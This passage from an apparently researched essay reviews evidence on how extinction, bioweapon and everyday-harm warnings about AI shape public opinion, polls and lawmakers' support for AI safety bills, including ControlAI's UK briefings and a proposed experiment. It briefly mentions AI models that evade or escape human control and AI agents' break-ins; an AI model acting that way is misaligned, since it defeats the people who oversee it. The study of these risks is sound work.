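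A follow-up tournament, *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (2025), looked for messages that would change people's behavior. Telling people about their own carbon footprints, a popular method, failed. *Reply to Loh and Ren* (2025) showed that five of 17 interventions worked among strong conservatives. The most effective was an exercise in which people imagined how to prevent harm to themselves. Among people who strongly doubted climate change, the estimated gain from that exercise was less than half as large and could have been due to chance. Disbelief in the danger may be a bigger obstacle than conservative politics.

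### When doom looks like manipulation

People may also resent alarming messages because they feel manipulated. In *Psychological inoculation against climate doom*, O'Boyle, Shores and van der Linden (2026) showed 521 British adults headlines about climate change and asked how manipulative each one was, on a scale from 1 to 7. Participants who had seen no warning about manipulation rated ordinary headlines 3.31 on average and doom headlines 4.40. Right-leaning participants were more suspicious of both kinds. But compared with ordinary headlines, doom headlines raised suspicion by 1.28 points on the left and 0.75 on the right, so sympathetic readers reacted to the change of tone at least as strongly.

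The other half of the participants first watched a short video about emotional manipulation in headlines. Their rating of the doom headlines rose to 5.34, while that of ordinary ones hardly changed. They also disliked and flagged doom headlines more often and shared them less. An opponent of AI regulation could similarly warn voters that campaigners will try to frighten them.

O'Boyle and colleagues also found that people who considered doom headlines more manipulative had weaker intentions to cut their own emissions, and they advise communicators to reconsider using doom messages for that reason. But their experiment gives reason to doubt that suspicion weakened those intentions. If it did, the video should have lowered intentions by about 0.12 points on a five-point scale, given how much suspicion it created, but intentions were 0.04 points higher in the group that saw it. People who don't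 want to cut their emissions may be quicker to call a frightening headline manipulative.

### From a vaccination to a vote

Suppose an advocate tells voters only that AI could end the human race. The climate results suggest that the message will spread, but that average support for any particular bill will barely move and some doubters will turn against it. Now suppose she adds that independent audits could catch, before release, a model that evades control, and that calling a named senator this week could affect the vote. The health research suggests that support should then rise modestly, and by more than it would after the warning alone. The direction of this prediction is more certain than the size, because none of the climate experiments compared the same alarming message with and without a policy remedy.

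People also have to believe that the remedy will work. A vaccine prevents the disease that the leaflet describes, but an audit may seem too weak to prevent extinction. Soares is in effect complaining that mild requests lack efficacy. An advocate can honestly answer him if she thinks audits would expose dangers in time for someone to act on them, but not if she thinks they would achieve nothing.

Climate change is an imperfect guide because people had taken sides on it long before these experiments. In the control group of the international study, liberals already believed in the danger more than conservatives did, by about a third of a standard deviation. Average belief across all countries was 86 out of 100, which left little room for a message to raise it. Concern about AI still crosses party lines, and many voters have heard much less argument about AI audits than about carbon taxes. Bernauer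 and McGrath expect framing to work best on people who know little about a subject or have weak views on it. An extinction warning could therefore help an AI bill more than doom messages helped climate policy, but it could also do more damage. Experiments on AI itself are better evidence of which effect to expect.

A woman who follows advice to get screened for cancer doesn't need anyone's vote, and she benefits even if nobody else is screened. By contrast, a voter who writes to Congress barely changes the chance that a bill passes, and if it does pass, she is protected whether she wrote or not. Fear therefore gives the voter less reason to act than it gives the patient, although contacting Congress has the advantage of being a single act.

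In this respect a legislator is more like the patient. She can sponsor a bill or vote for it, and her vote may decide the result in a closely divided committee, so an advocate can truthfully tell her that her actions will matter. But she might lose her job if she acts on a warning that her voters find absurd, a risk that patients rarely face when they take a doctor's advice.

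## How the public responds to different AI warnings

The main experiments on AI warnings measure how worried people become or which message they find most compelling, but a bill's sponsor needs to know whether a warning makes people more likely to support the bill. A warning can make someone more afraid of AI without increasing their support for independent audits.

### Extinction headlines and concern about present harms

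The largest experiments test Müller and Spielkamp's objection that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harms AI already causes. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

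In each experiment, one group read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about present harms, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep tone and political slant consistent across the groups. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

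The extinction headlines made AI seem more capable of causing existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. They mostly rose slightly:

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change after extinction headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (5-point scale) | First | +0.18 |
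| Capability (5-point scale) | Third | +0.12 |
| Capability (10-point scale) | Third | +0.14 |
| Likelihood (10-point scale) | Second | +0.36 |
| Likelihood (10-point scale) | Third | +0.07 |
| Impact (10-point scale) | Second | −0.42 |
| Impact (10-point scale) | Third | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four would pass the usual statistical test by chance. After they adjusted for this, only the first rise in the table was clearly more than chance. The drop of 0.42 points, the only sign of distraction, narrowly missed the threshold. It did not appear in the larger third experiment, whose results are precise enough to make a drop of more than about 0.2 points unlikely on any of the 10-point scales.

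Participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. But months of news coverage could affect people differently from a single reading.

### From worry to support for a bill

These results should reassure anyone who feared that extinction warnings would make the public forget about bias or job losses. They answer Müller and Spielkamp less fully, because the two were also worried about where research and scrutiny are directed. Survey participants can rate every danger highly, but a committee cannot use the same morning to examine both superintelligence and discriminatory hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI as human, also notes that the experiments do not settle what happens to funding and regulatory attention.

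The results also don't show that extinction warnings build support for regulation. To support a regulation, participants who now think AI is more capable of destroying humanity would also have to believe that the government should respond and that the regulation would help. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants about AI policies and about signing a petition for responsible AI development, but their article, which is about distraction, reports only the risk ratings.

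*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), provides some evidence on how perceived risk relates to policy preferences. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 people in seven countries, including about 2,000 Americans, pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal randomly combined an aim (safety or innovation), an authority (government or companies) and a level (national or international). Participants chose proposals that prioritized safety 12 percentage points more often than those that prioritized innovation. The preference for safety was stronger among people who considered AI risky, but it did not vary with left–right ideology.

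Warnings that make AI seem riskier might increase support for safety rules. Lundgren and Tallberg did not test this effect, because they randomly assigned the proposals but not people's views of the risk. Cautious people may both see more danger in AI and prefer strict rules. If so, a headline could change how dangerous they think AI is without changing their view of the rules.

Participants judged proposals for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare after reading about the benefits and risks of each. Their preference for safety was about equally strong in all three areas. The kind of harm may therefore matter less to people's support for safety rules than advocates assume. However, none of the proposals dealt with extinction, and they were broad principles rather than bills.

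### Which messages people find most compelling

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigners should talk to the public about concrete harms and leave out extinction. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans to find out what would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The messages covered six themes, with three on each: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set.

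Jobs had the highest average score of the six themes, and all three messages about children did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Existential risk had the lowest average score. It came last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so chance is unlikely to explain large differences between them. But the method only ranks messages against each other. Suppose a message about jobs would raise support for an audit bill by eight points, one about bioweapons by six and one about extinction by five. The extinction message would rank last in this kind of test, even though it would raise support for the bill.

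Three messages are also too few to represent a theme reliably. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message, about someone who found AI a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average rose to zero, meaning people picked the other two as most and least compelling about equally often. A different set of extinction messages might have scored better or worse too.

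Two of the researchers, Trippenbach and Scala, work at the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise people over AI risks. Their two co-authors work at Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They therefore have a professional interest in finding messages that campaigners can use. But they also say that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want extinction warnings to come last.

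Their explanation of the ranking is less convincing than the ranking itself. They suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives, but acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of this for AI. The first suggestion also fits poorly with Tannenbaum and colleagues' review of fear appeals, in which mentioning death made no detectable difference.

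Trippenbach and colleagues hope that campaigns about jobs and children will lead to general safeguards, such as safety testing and independent audits. They did not ask about any policy in their test, so it cannot show whether this would happen. They warn that such campaigns could lead only to shallow measures, such as age limits on chatbots. People in their focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. This is a serious problem for a strategy that relies on workers contacting Congress.

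The score for warnings about weapons of mass destruction may be the most useful result for the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act. Warnings about jobs and children scored higher, but neither theme fits the bill well. Only two themes, weapons and extinction, fit the bill's definition of catastrophic risk, and weapons scored higher. The weapons message appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, so an advocate who needs Republican votes has some reason to try it first.

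### An evening at Harvard

A defender of extinction warnings could object that a headline or one-line message is too short to convey the argument. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how an audience responded to a longer version. In March 2026, Nate Soares spent about 13 minutes at Harvard presenting the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience also asked questions.

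About 180 people attended, and the researchers could match before-and-after surveys for 89 of them. The surveys asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, if companies went largely unimpeded. The average answer rose by about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 gave the same answer both times. The median exaggerates the change because it moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band.

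People who had heard only a little about the subject changed their minds most. Of these 15 people, nine gave a higher answer afterwards and none gave a lower one. Among ten self-described experts, two gave a lower answer and none gave a higher one, though ten people are too few to show a pattern.

The audience was far from typical. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if some of them left because they were unimpressed, the matched answers exaggerate the talk's effect. The study also had no comparison group, and one of its two researchers gave the talk.

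The surveys are modest evidence for Soares's view that a blunt argument can persuade people willing to listen for an hour. But most voters will never hear that much argument about AI, and the surveys did not ask about legislation.

### How to compare warnings fairly

None of these studies gave one group a warning about extinction, another about bioweapons and a third about jobs, then asked all three about the same policy. A pollster could do this cheaply. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI 2026) described government testing of AI models to respondents as a check on whether the models could help with cyberattacks, bioweapons or nuclear attacks. A new poll could show that description to half its sample and one about models escaping human control to the other half.

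The sample would have to be larger than in most polls. If about three-quarters of people supported testing after reading one warning, reliably detecting a five-point difference with another would take roughly 1,100 people per warning. A good design would also include a group that read no warning, so that researchers could learn whether any of the warnings helped as well as which worked best.

### What Americans told pollsters in September 2026

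Pollsters, by contrast, ask representative samples of the public about actual policy choices, but they do not vary the warning. Several asked about AI in September 2026, when warnings from inside the AI companies were in the news.

Most people polled expressed some fear for humanity. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults in which about two-thirds saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The share was 70% among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% among Trump voters. Only 26% thought AI leaders' warnings were a marketing stunt. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reported that most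 Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

However, when Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Similarly, messages about weapons did better than messages about extinction in Trippenbach and colleagues' test. Quinnipiac's respondents had to pick one answer, so many of the 52% presumably fear autonomous AI too.

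More people supported oversight than held either fear. In the same poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Some supporters must therefore be among the 25% who were not concerned about human survival. One of their reasons may be distrust of the companies, since 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Advocates can appeal to that distrust without mentioning extinction.

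More people wanted to slow AI development than stop it. When Quinnipiac offered four options on pace, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% said AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, and 8% said too slowly.

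*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. The public therefore seems willing to hear both arguments, consistent with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that concern about one danger does not displace concern about another.

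### Did the warnings change opinion?

To answer this, pollsters would have to have asked the same questions before and after the warnings, and they seldom did. The table compares Quinnipiac's September results with the nearest earlier figures. Two of those come from the Quinnipiac University Poll of March 2026, also titled *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*. The others come from the 2023 poll that Kestin and Soares cite and from a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for restrictions on advanced AI.

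| Subject | Earlier answer | September 2026 answer | Same question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily life | 55% expected more harm than good from AI (March 2026) | 53% | Yes |
| Survival | 70% agreed that reducing extinction risk should be a global priority (2023) | 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival | No |
| Regulation | 74% thought the government was not doing enough (March 2026) | 86% supported independent safety standards | No |
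| Stopping | Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause (2025) | 30% wanted to stop until someone could evaluate safety | No |

The one repeated question shows no increase in pessimism, and the slight drop is well within the margin of error. The share expecting more harm than good had changed much more before then, rising from 44% in April 2025. Gallup (2026) also found that Americans became less favorable towards AI in 2026 after two years of improving attitudes. Still, the repeated question was about day-to-day life, so someone could become much more afraid of extinction without changing her answer.

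Opinion looks stable in the row on survival, but people can agree that a risk deserves priority without feeling concerned, or feel concerned and still rank other problems higher. The 2023 statement also compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* considers whether such comparisons put people off, perhaps because they do not seem credible, but finds no clear evidence that they do. People who reject the comparison may still support action on AI.

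Comparing results from a single pollster can also mislead when the questions differ. In March, 80% of Quinnipiac's respondents were concerned about AI, and in September 73% were concerned about its threat to human survival. These figures don't show a seven-point fall in concern, because the March question covered every worry about AI, including jobs. CBS News (2026) doesn't offer a better comparison, because its May poll asked about jobs and government policy. It found that 65% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

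Even identical questions would not isolate the effect of the warnings, because the summer's break-ins by AI agents may also have worried people.

### How much the wording matters

Support for stopping AI development can depend heavily on how the question is worded. Just under two-thirds of respondents supported an immediate pause in the Future of Life Institute's survey, compared with 48% in the Politico poll and 30% in Quinnipiac's. The answer options probably explain the differences. Events do not, because the Politico and Quinnipiac polls came within weeks of each other. Someone who wants AI companies to slow down may support a pause when a pollster proposes one, but choose slowing down when that is also an option. The lowest figure is therefore a better guide to how many people prefer a halt, while the highest is a better guide to how many would accept one.

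Two questions that mentioned China also gave very different results. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a December 2025 Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach that managed risks, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Three months later, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked voters whether the bigger risk was limited regulation or strict regulation that might let a country like China take the lead. Only 43% chose limited regulation, 33% chose strict regulation and 23% were unsure. Both questions named China, so the results more likely differed because almost everyone likes care, while "strict government regulations" sound burdensome. Advocates for an audit bill can expect opponents to describe it as strict government regulation.

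Party preferences varied in the same way. In late September AP-NORC found that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) gave the Democrats a 42% to 29% lead. Quinnipiac interviewed registered voters rather than all adults, but how the polls treated "neither" probably matters more. Only 13% of Quinnipiac's respondents volunteered that there was no difference between the parties.

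### Why a large majority may not decide a vote

Voters who agree on a principle can still disagree about a specific bill. The phrase "independent safety standards" does not specify who would write the standards, which companies would have to follow them or whether states could add their own. Fox News (2026) reported in May that voters largely agreed on the need for regulation but split 51% to 49% on whether the United States should coordinate with other countries. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, while six in ten Republicans opposed it.

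A legislator also has to consider how many people would change their vote over the issue. Suppose 86 of every 100 voters in her district want independent standards and nine do not. If only two of the 86 would vote against her for opposing the standards, and industry-funded ads could lead four others to vote against her for supporting them, she is safer opposing them. Quinnipiac found that 71% of voters preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails, but voters who say this when asked about AI may care much more about the cost of living when they vote.

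Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in 2025 and found that AI ranked low on lists of important problems. They also found that the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk barely affected Google searches for "AI regulation", but that these searches rose in August 2025, when news spread of a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. Search data are volatile, and these end a year before the warnings of September 2026, but they suggest that an identifiable victim can draw more attention to regulation than a warning of human extinction.

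With 86% already in favour of independent standards, warnings can't add much support. They could do more by making some people care enough to write to a senator or remember how the senator voted.

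## Studies of lawmakers and officials

A warning may lead a legislator to open an email but not to sponsor a bill. Field experiments have measured both lawmakers' attention and their support, but the one on AI measured only attention. The experiments on support concerned veterans and higher education.

### Emails to 7,300 state legislators

In late 2021, two political scientists and an AI think tank emailed the offices of all US state legislators, about 7,300 of them. In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) tested whether stories attract legislators' attention as well as expert information does on a subject as technical as AI. Each office received one of six emails at random. The emails told a story, gave neutral facts with a fact sheet, or, for the control group, only described the think tank. One version of each type emphasised technological competition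 and the other emphasised ethics. One story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and the other was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

All the emails invited the legislator to a webinar on AI that December. Schiff and Schiff counted how many offices clicked on the links, registered for the webinar or attended it. Compared with the control group, engagement was 28% higher among offices sent expert information and 34% higher among those sent a story. Schiff and Schiff consider the two equally effective. The increases are relative, so if 100 of every 1,000 control offices had engaged, for example, 128 of every 1,000 offices sent expert information would have done so, and 134 of every 1,000 sent a story.

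Offices responded equally well to messages about competition and ethics, and Schiff and Schiff write in their account of the study that this was true of both parties. Engagement was higher overall in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions, and in states that had not yet passed any law on AI.

None of the emails mentioned extinction. The ethical ones dealt with harms such as wrongful arrest, so the experiment compared the everyday harm frame with an argument about national competitiveness. It also measured legislators' interest in the subject, not their support for regulation. A legislator who opposes regulation might click on a link to find out what its advocates are planning. The experiment took place a year before the release of ChatGPT, when an email about AI was more novel than it is now. Legislators responded equally to the two familiar frames, but this is weak evidence of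 how they would respond to warnings of extinction, which many would find outlandish.

A message can also attract lawmakers' attention while reducing their support for a policy. In *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) tested messages about public investment in childcare on state legislators and found that stories could reduce their support for it. An advocate who opens with a vivid account of an AI system escaping its developer may therefore get a meeting with a legislator but lose their support for the policy.

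*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) compared about five million public Twitter messages on AI with those of members of Congress between 2017 and 2020. Congress tended to talk more about AI after the public did, but only when the public was discussing its economic effects, not its ethics. The study did not look at extinction as a separate theme, and some outside event may have prompted the public first and Congress later. Still, the result gives campaigners some reason to expect that talking about jobs will get Congress's attention.

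### Briefings that changed positions

The best evidence that information can change a legislator's position comes from *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer 2018), a study of an unnamed state legislature. Zelizer worked with a staffer for the legislature's Veterans Caucus, a group of members interested in veterans' affairs. The staffer met legislators one at a time and explained what certain bills would change, what problem they addressed and how much they would cost. He told them that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills.

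Zelizer's dissertation, *Legislating while Learning* (2018), reports that the study covered 76 legislators and 16 bills, for a total of 1,216 legislator-bill pairs. He randomly chose four bills for each legislator's briefing, so he could compare how the same legislator responded to bills that were and weren't included. Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills in their briefings and 8.1% of the others. That is one extra cosponsorship for about every 19 bills explained, or roughly one for every five briefings.

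The staffer criticized one bill for a drafting flaw, and legislators who heard about the flaw were less likely to cosponsor the bill or vote for it. An advocate who tells a legislator that superintelligence may kill everyone, and that an audit bill would do little to prevent it, could have a similar effect, because the advocate is also criticizing the bill.

Briefings also polarised the legislature, winning over members already inclined to support a bill but not those unlikely to. An average gain of five points may therefore include few of the wavering members who decide a close vote.

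*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports a later experiment in the same legislature, in which the caucus staffer briefed some legislators and a disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues gave others the same information. The staffer raised support by about four percentage points, after adjustment for differences between the bills. The campaigner was well known in the building and met 22 of his 24 legislators, but he did not raise support. He covered only about 90 legislator-bill pairs, which is probably too few to rule out a gain as large as the staffer's.

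Camp and colleagues ran three more experiments in a northern state, in which lobbyists for colleges emailed about 200 legislators asking them to tweet their support for education funding. Background information on the policy made no detectable difference in these experiments either. In one of them, nobody in either group tweeted. The researchers suggest that legislators are cautious about information from people who want something.

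If legislators respond more to who delivers a message than to what it says, an AI safety group may gain more by finding a trusted messenger, such as a legislator's own staff, than by improving its message. The messenger's influence also complicates any comparison of frames. Scientists often deliver warnings of extinction and trade unions often deliver warnings about jobs, so a legislator may be reacting to the visitor rather than to the argument.

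### What made AI bills partisan

A frame that appeals to one party can hurt a bill in a divided legislature. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) studied what turns an AI bill into a party fight. They surveyed state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and traced the history of AI laws in three states. They identify four possible triggers: how advocates define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who speaks for and against the bill, and which existing policy area it seems to belong to.

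Idaho's 2019 law on pretrial risk assessment is their clearest example of the first trigger. Courts use risk assessment software to estimate how risky it would be to release a defendant before trial. The bill originally required proof that the software was free of bias, and supporters spoke of racial discrimination. Opponents denied that the problem existed. The sponsor, a Republican, then argued that nobody could see how the software weighed each factor, and dropped the bias requirement. The Republican-dominated legislature passed the amended bill unanimously.

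In Illinois, the type of policy also changed. In 2019, both parties voted to require employers to tell job applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess their video interviews. In 2021, an amendment required some employers to report applicants' race to the state, and a small group of Republicans in each chamber voted against it.

The two Colorado cases differed mainly in who testified. In 2021, 12 civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported a bill against discrimination in insurance pricing, while insurers and chambers of commerce opposed it or asked for exemptions. No academics testified, and the vote followed party lines. In 2022, six academics supported a bill that paused new purchases of facial recognition systems by police and schools, and only two witnesses opposed it. Some Republicans who had opposed the insurance bill voted for this one, although it was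 stricter. Because the 2022 bill also covered schools, it was not purely about policing, an issue on which the parties already had fixed positions.

Jacobson and colleagues conclude that legislators cooperate more easily when AI seems to create a new problem than when it seems to worsen one they already argue about. None of their cases involved extinction, but the finding challenges the view that it is safer to warn about everyday harms. Arguments about racial bias split the parties most reliably. Loss of control over an AI system is a new problem that neither party is identified with, so a warning about it might divide them less, at least until a prominent politician takes it up.

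The two parties could still disagree about the remedy. In the survey, 67% of Democrats preferred formal government regulation of AI to lighter oversight, compared with 38% of Republicans. Members of both parties were about equally likely to support requiring companies to assess the risks of certain products, though only 45% of all respondents did. A warning of extinction is an argument for strict measures, such as a licensing system or a ban, which Republicans may oppose even if they accept the warning.

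These conclusions rest on little evidence. Only 129 legislators answered the survey, about 2% of those invited, and none came from California or Texas. The sample included roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so the survey could easily have missed a 15-point gap between the parties. The four laws differed in many ways at once, and all of them passed, so they provide little evidence about bills that failed because of partisanship. The researchers think cooperation has become harder since 2022, as AI companies have learned to lobby and lawmakers have moved from disclosure rules to stronger ones.

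### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. Here too, Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations of most of AI's effects, but Democrats supported more of the policies in the survey.

ChatGPT appeared between the two surveys. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The share who expected AI to have a negative overall effect by 2100 rose from 35% to 55%.

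Extinction warnings may have contributed, since there were several in the spring of 2023, but the survey can't separate their effect from that of the new chatbots, whose abilities the officials had also just seen. It does show that officials' views can change quickly, and that Republicans moved further than Democrats, the opposite of what people who fear polarisation would expect. These figures are more than three years old, and the officials had little say over advanced AI. Most thought they were unlikely to make any decisions about AI in the next few years, and 52% felt too poorly informed to do so.

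### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

More recent evidence comes from ControlAI, which is carrying out the briefing plan Gabriel Alfour devised. ControlAI reports briefing more than 300 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany since November 2024. The British campaign is the furthest along and tests the claim that politicians will avoid the word "extinction".

ControlAI's campaign asks lawmakers to sign a three-paragraph statement. When the group showed a draft to staffers and members of Parliament (MPs), they predicted that nobody would sign it with the word "extinction" in it. García Martínez, who leads the briefings, reported in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) that one in three of the lawmakers she met had signed. By February 2026 she had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 to lawmakers in person and 14 to staff alone, and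 more than 100 lawmakers had signed (García Martínez, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*). The signatories came from several parties, and she noticed few differences between parties in how the meetings went.

lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, gives a total of 125 signatures by May 2026, from a team of about three people. Of these, 93 were from the two Houses of Parliament, in almost equal numbers, and 32 were from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About 48.5% of the lawmakers who had not already signed did so after a meeting. If that rate applies to all of the 160 or so meetings, roughly 78 people signed after one, and the other 47 signed by email or before their meeting began.

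That second group suggests that support spread from one lawmaker to another. García Martínez describes slow progress to the first ten signatures, steady growth to between 40 and 50, and faster growth after that, as supporters introduced their colleagues. This fits Zelizer's dissertation, which found that legislators' positions depend heavily on cues from close colleagues, more so than earlier studies had suggested. Lawmakers may find a warning reasonable when it comes from a colleague, even if it would sound eccentric from a campaigner.

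So the staffers were wrong, and the word "extinction" does not by itself prevent a cross-party group of politicians from signing something. It is much less clear whether the word helped.

The conversion rate covers only the lawmakers who chose to attend. García Martínez first looked for lawmakers interested in AI, then wrote to others without an introduction and followed up persistently. Those who agreed to a 45-minute meeting about AI risk were likely more curious or more worried than those who ignored the invitation. The 46 or so MPs who have signed are only about 7% of the House of Commons.

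The statement is also milder than the campaign's reputation. Signatories do not have to say that AI may cause human extinction. They acknowledge that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk a global priority. They also praise specialised AI for its benefits to growth and medicine, say that superintelligent systems would compromise security, and ask for the binding regulation that the government had already promised. Some lawmakers may have signed only because they wanted that regulation.

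García Martínez uses several arguments together in the meetings, and any of them could have persuaded someone. She shows the list of famous people who signed the 2023 statement on extinction before she explains the danger, because she thinks the claim would carry little weight coming from her. She also brings newspaper articles and opinion polls, and points out that engineers must prove a bridge safe before anyone drives over it. She says that sexualised deepfakes, an everyday harm, led some lawmakers to look into AI more closely.

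Above all, ControlAI had no comparison group. Nobody gave similar lawmakers the same briefing with bioweapons or fraud in place of extinction, so we don't know whether more or fewer of them would have signed a statement about those risks. lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and finds it among the fastest at recruiting lawmakers, but those campaigns were about subjects such as climate change and a referendum on the European Union, so the comparison doesn't show which AI message works best. lgonza and a co-author also belong to a community that ControlAI staff helped to found, which they disclose.

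Lawmakers who accept the warning may support modest safeguards for a while and then want something stronger. In March 2026, a cross-party group of 11 MPs backed a moderate amendment that would let the government order the shutdown of data centres or AI models in an emergency. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who had signed the statement, drafted the amendment with ControlAI's help. But García Martínez says her conversations have moved on from binding regulation to prohibiting superintelligence, and Sobel has since introduced a bill to prohibit it, which ControlAI wrote. Such bills from individual members very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. More than 70 lawmakers asked the government to support the bill, but it rejected the idea in September 2026, according to Stan (2026), *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

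One of García Martínez's anecdotes also matches the research on fear appeals. A lawmaker interrupted her to ask what he could do about the problem, saying he could go home "very aware" of it and still not know. She now mentions practical steps much earlier in the meeting.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies sent lawmakers the same bill with different warnings. An organisation could do so with methods already used by Zelizer and by Schiff and Schiff.

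It would begin with a model bill that any state could adopt, requiring independent audits and incident reports from developers of the most advanced AI. Every state legislator's office would get the same one-page summary and the same request to sponsor the bill. Only the opening paragraph would vary:

- a system that escapes human control could end the human race;
- a model could help someone make a biological weapon;
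- AI is already helping fraudsters and harming children;
- no warning, only a description of the bill.

The fourth version would show whether any warning did better than none. The paragraphs should match in length, tone and the standing of the experts they cite. The bill would also have to address all three dangers to some extent. Otherwise, the everyday harm letter would fail because it promised something the bill didn't contain.

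Researchers would then record several outcomes, from easiest to hardest to achieve: whether the office opened the summary, whether it agreed to a meeting, and whether the legislator sponsored the bill or publicly supported it. An extinction warning might get the most emails opened but attract the fewest sponsors, and researchers who measured only attention would conclude that it was the most effective message.

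With 7,300 offices, each version would go to about 1,825. If 10% of offices agreed to a meeting after receiving one version of the letter, the experiment could reliably detect a difference of about three percentage points between that version and another. Congress has too few offices for such precision, so state legislatures are the better place to start. However, state legislators may respond differently from senators whom national reporters question about AI every week.

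The sender may matter more than the content, so half the letters could come from an advocacy group and half from university researchers, whom members of both parties said they would consult on AI's social and ethical effects. Legislators also talk to each other, and Zelizer found signs that the effect of a briefing spread to colleagues who had not received it. If an office that received the extinction letter discussed it with one that received the bioweapons letter, the difference between their responses would shrink. To measure this spillover, researchers could send a single version to every office in some chambers and mix the versions in others. They should also decide in advance which legislators count as waverers, perhaps from past votes on technology bills, and report the results for that group separately.

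The experiment could also test for a radical flank effect if half the letters in each group mentioned that other campaigners want to ban superintelligence altogether. Those letters should attract more sponsors for the audit bill if contrast with the ban has a stronger effect than association with it, and fewer if association has the stronger effect.

The organisation would have to believe every warning it sent, because otherwise it would be misleading legislators in order to study them. Many AI safety groups worry about both bioweapons and loss of control, so they could meet this condition. The organisation would also have to accept that some offices might receive a worse argument than it could have given them, but this already happens because campaigners choose their arguments without knowing which are worse.

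## Which arguments accompanied the measures governments adopted

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill by state senator Scott Wiener on 29 September 2024 and signed another of Wiener's exactly a year later. The governor, the sponsor and most of the dangers addressed were the same, so comparing the bills can rule out some explanations of the veto.

### What SB 1047 would have required

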